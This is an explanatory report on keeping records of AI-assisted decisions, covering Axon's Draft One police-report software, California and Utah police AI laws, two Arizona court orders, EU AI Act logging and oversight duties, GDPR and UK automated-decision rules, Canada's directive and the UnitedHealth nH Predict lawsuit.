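Utah acted before California. Its S.B. 180 took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The Utah Legislature lists three main provisions: police agencies must have a policy on generative AI, reports written with it must carry a disclaimer, and their authors must certify that they have checked the reports for accuracy. None of these requires agencies to keep the AI's draft, so a reader can learn that AI helped with a report but not which sentences it wrote. A 2026 bill, S.B. 205, would keep the disclaimer and the certification. The version published by the Utah Legislature would also require agencies to post information on their websites.

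In July 2026, CNA, a US research organisation, compared police AI laws in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. It describes California's as specific to police reports, with draft retention and audit trails, and Texas's as focused on transparency and due process.

Some prosecutors acted before legislators did. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. In a memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the office described an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. It warned that an officer who testified that such a report was accurate would be proven wrong.

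### What Axon keeps now

While the bill was before the legislature, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon then added a draft retention feature for US state and local police, but not for police in other countries. According to its release notes (Axon, 2025), the update was due to reach US law enforcement customers on 11 December 2025, three weeks before the law took effect.

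According to the May 2026 edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, the feature that stores drafts is off by default because Axon did not want to start storing them before a department had updated its own policies. That is reasonable for a department in Ohio, for example, but a California department that leaves the feature off is breaking the law unless it saves the drafts in some other way.

When the feature is on, Draft One saves the text as it was before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. It does not save the edited versions. An administrator can search for the originals by officer or recording, or by report if the department uses Axon's records system, and download them as plain text. The audit trail now also records when the software finishes a draft, when anyone downloads or deletes an original, and when an administrator changes the retention settings. The record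 of settings changes is valuable because it would show if a department had switched retention off for a month.

A department could unintentionally lose first drafts through the software's deletion rules. An optional setting deletes each draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it. Suppose a department keeps footage of traffic stops for two years and the reports for ten. With that setting on, it would lose the first drafts after two years and violate California's law for the other eight. Axon warns departments in this position not to use the setting. A similar problem arises when a department seals part of a case and redacts the narrative, because the software then deletes the whole original draft. Axon advises departments that want the draft to download it first.

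### What the first draft can show

An auditor who has the first draft, the signed report and the recording can often trace a sentence in the report, such as "He reached towards his waistband," to its source.

| Where the sentence appears | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the signed report | A person added it after the software produced the draft | Who added it, when, and whether from memory or from the video |
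| Only in the first draft | A person removed it | Who removed it, and why |
| In both, and someone said it on the recording | The software took it from the audio, and nobody changed it | Whether the officer checked it |
| In both, but nobody said it on the recording | The software put it into the draft | Whether the software invented it or the officer supplied it |

The last row, the officer's added notes, is the most troublesome. Before Draft One writes the narrative, it prompts the officer to speak or type extra details, which it then includes. Axon does not store these notes, and the audit trail records only that the officer provided some. If an officer types "reached for waistband" into the notes box, that detail will appear in the first draft and look like the software's work. An officer could therefore blame the AI for a detail he made up, or have trouble proving that the AI did not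 invent one he reported honestly.

If the audit trail shows that the officer added no notes, the auditor can rule out notes as the explanation, but there may be others. In departments that use Axon's own records system, the software also uses what the officer has already entered in other fields of the report, so the auditor would need a snapshot of those fields from when the software ran.

The law's definition does not fit this way of working very well, because a draft that includes details the officer typed is hardly the work of AI alone, even if AI chose all the words. It is also somewhat unclear which draft counts as the first, since an officer can ask for a shorter or longer version, add details, or discard the draft and start again. Axon describes the saved original as the initial version that the officer reviewed before inserting it, but its guide does not explain what happens to earlier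 attempts. If an officer inserts the third attempt, California's law seems to require keeping the first, while an auditor would want all three.

Even without the first draft, a recording is sometimes enough to explain an error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators, retells a healthcare worker's account of an AI-written medical note. The patient had HIV and had mentioned pine needles in the yard, and the software described the patient as an intravenous drug user. Anyone who compared such a note with the audio would see where the error came from. A police report that turned an innocent remark into an admission would be just as easy to check if the department still had the recording.

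A department could also use the comparison to judge the software, for example by counting how often officers corrected a name, a time or a description of who did what in 300 pairs of first drafts and signed reports. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains that software will compare such pairs for another purpose, to learn each department's preferred terms and formatting so that officers have less to edit. The software will keep a rule only if the rule appears in more than 60 percent of a department's pairs, and will delete its temporary copies within six hours. These limits protect people's privacy, but the 60 percent threshold also filters out the rare factual corrections that an auditor would most want to see. A department that has switched on draft retention can count those corrections itself.

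### A minimum number of changes

Axon's Draft One has two optional features meant to make officers read the draft. The first requires them to change a minimum share of the words, which a department can set at 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. If a report falls short, the software can either block it or show a warning and let it through.

A standard draft is 300 to 500 words. For a 400-word draft, the 10 percent setting requires 40 changed words. Axon counts words as changed if the officer moves them, deletes them or types them into the bracketed gaps. An officer could meet the requirement by moving one 40-word paragraph or cutting the last few sentences. An officer could also meet it by filling in five gaps with eight words each, without necessarily reading the sentences in between.

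The rule can also penalise a careful officer. Suppose the draft's only error is saying that the suspect was holding a knife, and the officer corrects it by inserting "not". The officer must then change 39 more words before the software will accept the report, or 159 more at the 40 percent setting. The extra rewording would make the one correction that mattered harder for an auditor to find.

Axon's plan to have its software learn each department's style would add to the problem. Officers can currently meet part of the quota with changes they would have made anyway, such as replacing "vehicle" with "car". If the software learns to write "car", they will have to find something else to change.

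A better rule would depend on the draft's content. The software could ask the officer to confirm each name, time, weapon and injury against the recording, and log each confirmation. Officers could still click through without checking, but each confirmation would concern a specific fact. The officer also needs to be able to watch the recording. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, by default people in that role can read transcripts, and use Draft One if they have permission, but cannot play the video.

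### Absurd sentences

The second feature inserts ridiculous sentences into the draft, and the officer cannot file the report without removing them. One of Axon's examples is "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." In another, a criminal is sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool.

The inserted errors are a useful check because they stop an officer who copies the draft into a report without looking at it. But an officer can skim for inserted errors such as the squirrels, delete them, and leave a wrong address in the line above. As the Federation of American Scientists' memo points out, the inserted errors are unlike those that AI is likely to make, though nobody has yet tested how much this matters.

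AI occasionally makes a mistake this obvious. The memo describes a case in Utah in which a film was playing in the background of a recording, and the software reportedly wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. Mistakes like that do little harm because everyone notices them. But a different film might have led the software to write that the suspect had a gun, and a reader could easily miss that error.

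Unlike the planted errors described earlier, the absurd sentences don't give a catch rate. Draft One blocks a report until the officer has removed them all, so every filed report is free of them. The audit events that Axon lists don't include blocked attempts, and the saved original doesn't contain the absurd sentences because the software adds them later. A department therefore can't tell whether an officer found them all right away or tried to file the report three times.

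Both features depend on the software working properly. According to EFF, Axon told the police in Frederick about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

The signature requirement also has a loophole. Officers who use Draft One with another company's records system can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks them to sign. If an officer copies text this way and never signs, the log shows a request without a signature, just as it would if the officer had abandoned the draft. An auditor who wants to find every report containing AI text should therefore start from the requests rather than the signatures.

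### Do officers catch the errors, and do they save time?

The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University that came closer to a real test. Researchers asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo does not give the share of problems they caught. It also cautions that officers might do better on the job, since this was a university exercise and nobody had trained them to edit text written by AI.

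The same project had three kinds of AI write police reports and found errors that mattered. In one assault case, the input indicated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. That sentence reads well, and an officer could easily leave it in. In court, it might suggest that the injuries were minor.

Departments buy this software mainly to save time. According to the memo, vendors such as Axon and Truleo have claimed to cut the time officers spend on reports by 80 to 90 percent. But *No man's hand* by Ian Adams and colleagues (2024), the only randomised trial cited in the California committee's analysis, found no measurable difference in that time. The committee suggests this may be because officers still have to review and edit the draft carefully. EFF describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some departments reporting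 no real savings and others very pleased. One trial of an early version can't show whether later versions save time, and savings probably vary with the kind of report.

A large time saving would not be an entirely good sign, however. If a report takes 40 minutes to write by hand and the software cuts this by 80 percent, the officer spends eight minutes filling the gaps, reading the draft and correcting it. That is not enough time to rewatch a half-hour recording. An officer writing from memory might not rewatch it either, but would have to think about what happened before writing it down.

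### Two court orders in Arizona

The missing draft became a problem in court in the autumn of 2026, when Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of Maricopa County, Arizona, was deciding whether police had shown probable cause, meaning enough reason to believe that the person they had arrested had committed the crime. At this stage, the court relies largely on the officer's written account.

In the first case, a state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October on suspicion of drunk driving, speeding and having an open container of alcohol. The trooper's statement described a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour, a smell of alcohol and a failed eye test. It ended with a notice that the report "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and that all the facts came from the trooper's account. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* quotes Fenzel's order. He wrote that the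 trooper's original account was not included, so he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the factual allegations. He could not determine probable cause "at this time" and released the driver.

Fenzel did not dismiss the case or exclude the report as evidence. Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that he said the case could still go forward. Prosecutors later charged the driver, and the court scheduled a 12 November arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges. The driver did not attend, according to the Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*, and the charges continued.

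The second case began on 12 November, when police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a disturbance at a home. The officer had used Draft One. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, but ABC15 reports that this was because of the facts in the narrative, which mentioned no specific threats and stated that the woman had not moved towards the alleged victim. It therefore did not show that anyone had reason to fear immediate injury. He found probable cause for the two lesser charges, disorderly conduct and criminal damage, but added that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. The county attorney's office passed the charges to the town's prosecutor for review.

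So only the first order depended on the use of AI. The same commissioner issued both orders, and the Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue. Another court could reasonably decide that an officer's signature is enough, since the officer vouches for every sentence, including any the AI wrote.

The Gilbert police had used Draft One since the fall of 2025, and Axon's retention feature had been available for almost a year. If they had kept the first draft, Fenzel could have compared it with the signed report and seen in a few minutes what the officer had changed. But the officer's spoken or typed notes would still have been missing. In the drunk-driving case, Fenzel specifically wanted the account that the trooper had given to the software. California's law might not have preserved that account either, because it requires agencies to keep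 the AI's draft and identify the recordings used to produce it, but not to keep the officer's notes.

Prosecutors tried to solve the problem with a better disclaimer. Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office sent police agencies suggested wording, while admitting that it did not know what judges were looking for. In it, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and formatting, and that the officer provided all the facts. This might be true if the officer typed out a full account and asked a program to tidy it up. But Draft One takes its facts from a recording and writes the narrative before the officer has written anything, so an officer who added this wording to a Draft One report would usually be signing an inaccurate statement, and the saved first draft could be used to prove it.

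## What does the law require to be recorded?

California's SB 524 is unusual in requiring police agencies to keep the AI's first draft. Most laws on automated decisions are meant to make the systems safe or to guarantee people a human decision, and they contain much less about records. To find out whether its log is adequate, an agency has to check whether each law requires it to keep the model output, keep the human edits, and name the person who made them, and how long it must keep these records.

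### The EU's duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or credit. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the invented example, the benefits agency is the deployer, and the company that sold it the claims model is the provider.

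The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to spotting when the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the Article doesn't list what an entry must contain, so a provider could log each claim's score, the model version and any errors, leave out the official's decision, and argue that this was enough.

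The exception is remote biometric identification, for example a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 12(3), its log must include at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Under Article 14(5), those people are the two or more competent people who must each separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats it as disproportionate.

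This list is the only minimum content that Article 12 prescribes, and it includes the verifiers' names but not their conclusions. If one verifier confirms a match and the other rejects it, the log can omit both conclusions and still contain everything on the list.

Mahale argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) that the three general purposes concern the system as a whole. A provider can log enough to monitor a system's performance and still be unable to say which search, tool or model step determined one contested decision. Authorities will be able to demand the logs, but for most systems the provider decides how detailed they are.

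### Does effective oversight require a record of overrides?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A provider therefore has to build in some way to override the output, but the Article doesn't expressly require the system to record when someone uses it.

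*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that Article 12 already requires more than ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors when people and AI make high-risk decisions together. It says many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from a lack of human oversight, and that a log of the software's behaviour would miss them. The paper calls this omission the interaction-trace gap.

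Its proposed log would record when authority passes from one party to another, when a person checks the output, how errors are repaired, and who is responsible for the final decision. It would also compare the system's declared role with its observed one. That comparison would be useful for a tool like the Polish job centres' profiling software, which could officially be overridden but effectively determined the decision in many areas.

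The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a chatbot that misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. Neither example tests the proposal in a working organisation. No employee reviewed the chatbot's replies before the passenger saw them, so the case provides little evidence about whether logging overrides would help.

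The wording of the Act is a serious obstacle to this reading. The legislators required logs to identify human reviewers for only one class of system, and a court could conclude that they left the others out on purpose. However, Article 12(3) sets a minimum for biometric systems and doesn't limit what the general duty covers elsewhere. If officials suddenly start overriding a benefits model twice as often, the model may well have developed a fault, and a deployer that doesn't count overrides could miss it. This is a good argument for treating overrides as relevant events, but a weaker one for keeping both versions of every letter, because a count would reveal the same trend.

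Janssen considers Article 14 a better basis than Article 12 for requiring a richer log, because a record that lacks the facts in question can't show that effective oversight was possible. Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires such a log, and warns that a good record is only evidence of oversight and does not by itself fulfil the duty.

Practical advice mostly recommends recording more than the text of the law requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where cases go next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

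A non-binding guide to record-keeping from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes an example log for a system that helps decide promotions. The log identifies the user behind each action and includes the scores, the assessors' notes, the decision and its justification. This is close to a change-tracking log, but the example doesn't specify that the system's first score must be kept if an assessor changes it.

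AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* is less demanding. It lists a governance model with a person involved, rather than a log of overrides, as the measure for the power to override. For automation bias, it suggests a "forced error mode" that tests how far users trust the system, much like the planted errors described earlier.

Companies might not record which person oversaw a decision unless they are told to. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) followed a startup that makes AI for industrial training and prepared for the Act voluntarily, since its products were not high-risk. Its logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual overseer. Staff tended to see requirements meant mainly for outside verification as box-ticking, and prioritised those that helped users or their own work. This is only one small company, but if a supplier logs only "the agency",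 the agency has to link each action to official 218 itself.

Under the current text, a deployer that keeps no record of individual overrides has not clearly broken the Act, but it would struggle to show an inspector that its staff ever used the power Article 14 gives them.

### When the EU duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them a few days beforehand. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two new dates:

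- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as those for benefits and credit
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as medical devices.

The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Mahale quotes the regulation's explanation for the delay, that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the model's design could therefore be exempt from these duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the benefits agency's exemption would end by then.

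Mahale points out that the postponement did not cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duty. People have this right when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. During those sixteen months, a person refused a benefit could ask what part the model played, and the agency might have no record to answer from.

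An agency might reply that the right has no practical effect yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed too. Mahale treats the right as already in effect, and a court may have to decide. Either way, an agency with a change-tracking log could easily explain its decisions. For claim DB-20417, it would explain that the model recommended refusal and that an official awarded the benefit because of a letter the model did not have.

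### Six months, or longer

Under the AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The duty for providers is in Article 19, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19*, and the duty for deployers is in Article 26(6), summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

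Six months is short for a benefit decision. If the agency had kept the entry for DB-20417 only that long, it could have deleted it in September 2026, eighteen months before the new manager challenged the award. The agency would have trouble arguing that six months suits a system whose decisions people can dispute for years. A sensible period would run at least until the last date for an appeal or a demand for repayment. Under the Act, the provider must keep its technical documentation, which describes how the system works in general, for ten years. Mahale notes that this description can be kept twenty times as long as the record of individual decisions.

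The words "under their control" also matter when the supplier and the agency each hold part of the record. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and officials edit the letters in the agency's case-management software, the supplier holds the log of outputs and the agency holds the edits. The duty covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, so the edits may fall outside it if the case-management software is a separate product. The agency should settle in the contract who keeps each part and for how long, or one part may be deleted before the other.

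### Two logging standards

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. If a company follows a "harmonised" European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation.

A November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sampled in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lets an organisation choose which events to log according to risk. It requires logging functions to make events traceable to one another where risk management needs this and the technology allows it. Its examples of log entries include a "user override event", and an override can be entered by hand. The example is only an illustration and does not oblige anyone to log every override.

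The draft also has a clause on events triggered by human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association, describes these as interventions by users or operators. Most of what VDE lists for a log entry concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The list also includes timestamps and user identities "where privacy permits". It does not mention the text before and after a human edit, which an auditor would need to compare two versions of a letter.

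The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to the AI Act. According to VDE's summary, the draft includes requirements for using risk management to choose which events to log, monitoring by providers and deployers, instructions for use, and remote biometric identification, and refers to the international standard for help with design. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the technical foundations set at the international level and the legal fit handled at the European level.

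Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. Comments on the European draft closed on 20 August 2026. In September, Mahale found no harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal, so companies could not yet rely on the presumption. iTeh Standards lists June 2027 as the expected publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

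The standards may not settle whether overrides must be recorded. The European Commission's two-sentence request for a logging standard requires it to cover everything in Article 12. Mahale calls this circular, because Article 12 leaves the details to the standard and the request refers the drafters back to Article 12. The drafters can add a record of overrides but have not been told to.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

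Under data protection law, it matters whether a person really took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Refusing a disability benefit would count as a significant effect, so the agency needs either an exception or an official who really decides.

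*Constitutive vs. Corrective (2026)* interprets Article 22 of the GDPR as a test of whether a human was present in the chain of decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as a requirement for effective oversight. An official who rubber-stamps every output is present but doesn't provide that oversight. The paper concludes that someone who monitors a system from outside and can intervene may protect people better than someone who must sign off on every case.

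The difference is smaller in practice, because regulators do not accept a person's mere presence under Article 22 either. The EU's data protection authorities stated in guidelines finalised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

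The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it merely supplied information, while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

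The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would owe no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

This makes acceptance rates legally significant. Suppose an outside company scores benefit claims, and the log shows that officials refused 970 of the 1,000 claims with a poor score. A claimant could use that figure to argue that the agency draws strongly on the score and that the company has therefore made an automated decision. The agency could answer with evidence that officials examined each file and agreed for their own reasons. The court set no percentage, and a high rate is ambiguous for the reasons given earlier. The ruling's reach is also less clear when one agency both produces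 the score and makes the decision. The more natural question then is whether the official's involvement was meaningful.

### The UK's version

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

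The new rules allow more solely automated decisions than the old ones did. An organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so an agency would still need a specific legal justification to let software alone decide disability claims.

The ICO warns in its guidance on AI and data protection that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them. It also advises organisations to record each decision an AI system makes, whether the person affected asked for human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed it. The ICO wrote this guidance before the 2025 Act and put it under review when the Act passed, but the advice applies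 equally well to the new test of meaningful involvement.

### The log as proof

Neither the GDPR nor the UK version has a rule requiring organisations to log each override. But both require organisations to be able to show that they comply, and this can decide a case. In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud, Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that it had not shown their involvement to be more than symbolic.

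A benefits agency in Uber's position could use a change-tracking log to prove several of the things the regulators ask about. The written delegation linked to official 218 shows authority to change the outcome. The list of documents the official opened shows access to the evidence, and past overrides show that officials sometimes use that authority. The override in DB-20417 is itself strong evidence, but when officials accepted the output, the agency also needs results from blind reviews or planted errors.

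Data protection law also limits how long an agency may keep its logs. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but it forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary for its purpose. Defending a decision against an appeal is a good reason to keep a log, but only until the decision can no longer be appealed. An agency that wants to study overrides over ten years should remove the names or find a separate justification.

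### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government asks departments directly about overrides. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards, and publish the result.

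The questions include whether people can override the system's decisions and whether the department has a process for logging overrides. Others are whether the audit trail records all the system's recommendations or decisions, identifies which version of the system was used for each one, and shows who the authorised decision-maker is.

However, a department can answer "no" to the question about override logs and still use the system. The answers add up to a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. A human must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. Safeguards such as an override log earn points, and a department with at least 80 percent of the available points gets a 15 percent reduction in its risk score.

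Level III starts just above 50 percent, so a system with a raw score of 58 percent would be at Level III, but the reduction would bring it below 50 percent and into Level II. A department could therefore promise to log human overrides and, partly as a result, no longer need a human to make the decision.

The directive leaves retention to the government's general rules on records. Canada's Privacy Regulations require federal institutions to keep personal information for at least two years after they last use it for an administrative purpose, unless the person agrees to earlier disposal. That is four times the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, but it is too short for a dispute that begins more than two years after the decision.

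### Lenders and employers in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of these laws, but some older, narrower rules protect part of the record. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, including any credit score, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Lenders must also keep the notice and any written statement of reasons. An examiner can then compare the score with the outcome and identify a probable override, but the rule doesn't require the lender to name the employee who made it.

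California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated systems since October 2025. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, including data that a system produces about applicants and data that reflect employment decisions. An employer that lets software rank applicants would have to keep the rankings even after a manager had chosen someone. The regulations do not require a step-by-step history of how the manager departed from the ranking. Such a requirement would be closer to the FDA's Part 11 rules for drug companies' electronic records.

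### The rules side by side

"Implied" in this table means that the rule does not explicitly state the requirement, but an organisation would find it hard to prove compliance without the record.

| Rule | Model output | Human change | Named person | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Implied | Disputed | Not expressly | Six months |
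| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Input data behind each match | Not expressly | Yes, the verifiers | Six months |
| GDPR and UK data protection law | Implied | Implied | Implied | None; no longer than necessary |
| Canada's directive and questionnaire | Asked about | Asked about | Asked about | Two years for personal information, under separate regulations |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit | Yes, if used in the evaluation | Final decision only | No | 25 months |
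| California employment regulations | Yes | Final decision only | No | Four years |

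## Who is held answerable, and how does being logged change behaviour?

Several of these rules lead an organisation to record who made or approved a decision. The recorded name alone does not show who caused any harm or who should answer for it.

In another version of claim DB-20417, official 218 overlooks the physiotherapist's letter and confirms the refusal at 14:13. The claimant goes six months without the benefit and then wins an appeal. The log proves that the official confirmed the refusal, but other factors may have contributed to the mistake. The model had run more than two hours before anyone scanned the letter, and nobody had set the system to rerun it when new evidence arrived. The red banner pushed the official towards refusal. The agency might also have expected each official to decide 40 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about eleven minutes per claim.

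Deciding who should answer for the harm means asking what each person's duties were and what they could have done differently. The official should have read the letter, if there was time. Only the manager could have lowered the target. The clerk who scanned the letter might have prevented the harm by scanning it earlier, but did nothing wrong by working through the post in order. The agency would normally owe the claimant the missing payments whoever was at fault.

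### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing its cooling water. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. A log of the operators' actions would have supported those headlines, and only a record of what the control panel displayed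 would have explained why shutting off the pumps seemed sensible.

Even a good record may not change public opinion. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. Before the crash, Airbus had started replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. After searchers recovered the flight recorders, the official report listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training among the causes. American news coverage still focused on the pilots.

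The order in which information comes out also matters. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver looking down, and within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while that software was driving.

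Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, inquiries had blamed the manufacturer.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't address legal liability. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Someone who calls an official a moral crumple zone still has to work out how much blame the official deserves.

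A log can protect the official if it also covers the organisation's choices. The entry for each decision could link to the number of cases assigned that day, the target in force, the person who approved the cut-off, and any warnings staff had raised about the model. An auditor could then see that official 218 had 40 claims to decide and that a manager had set that number. But the organisation usually designs the log and may leave these things out.

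### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth depends partly on such information. The insurer's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to help plan patients' care in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. The program compares each patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, by a critic of the industry. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

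The news organisation STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint, citing STAT, alleges the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the model.

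A one percent margin on a predicted stay of 20 days is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average, an employee with 50 such patients would have ten extra days to divide among them, and a single patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that total.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling it a "care support tool" in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and decides.

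Even if a physician did decide every denial, a target for coordinators could have affected which cases reached the physicians, and when. A log of denials would show the physician's name but not the pressure on the coordinator. To detect that pressure, an auditor would need the predicted days, the coordinator's recommendation, the physician's decision and the target in force at the time. If lengths of stay moved closer to the predictions just after managers introduced the target, and neither the model nor the patients had changed, that would be strong evidence that the target influenced them.

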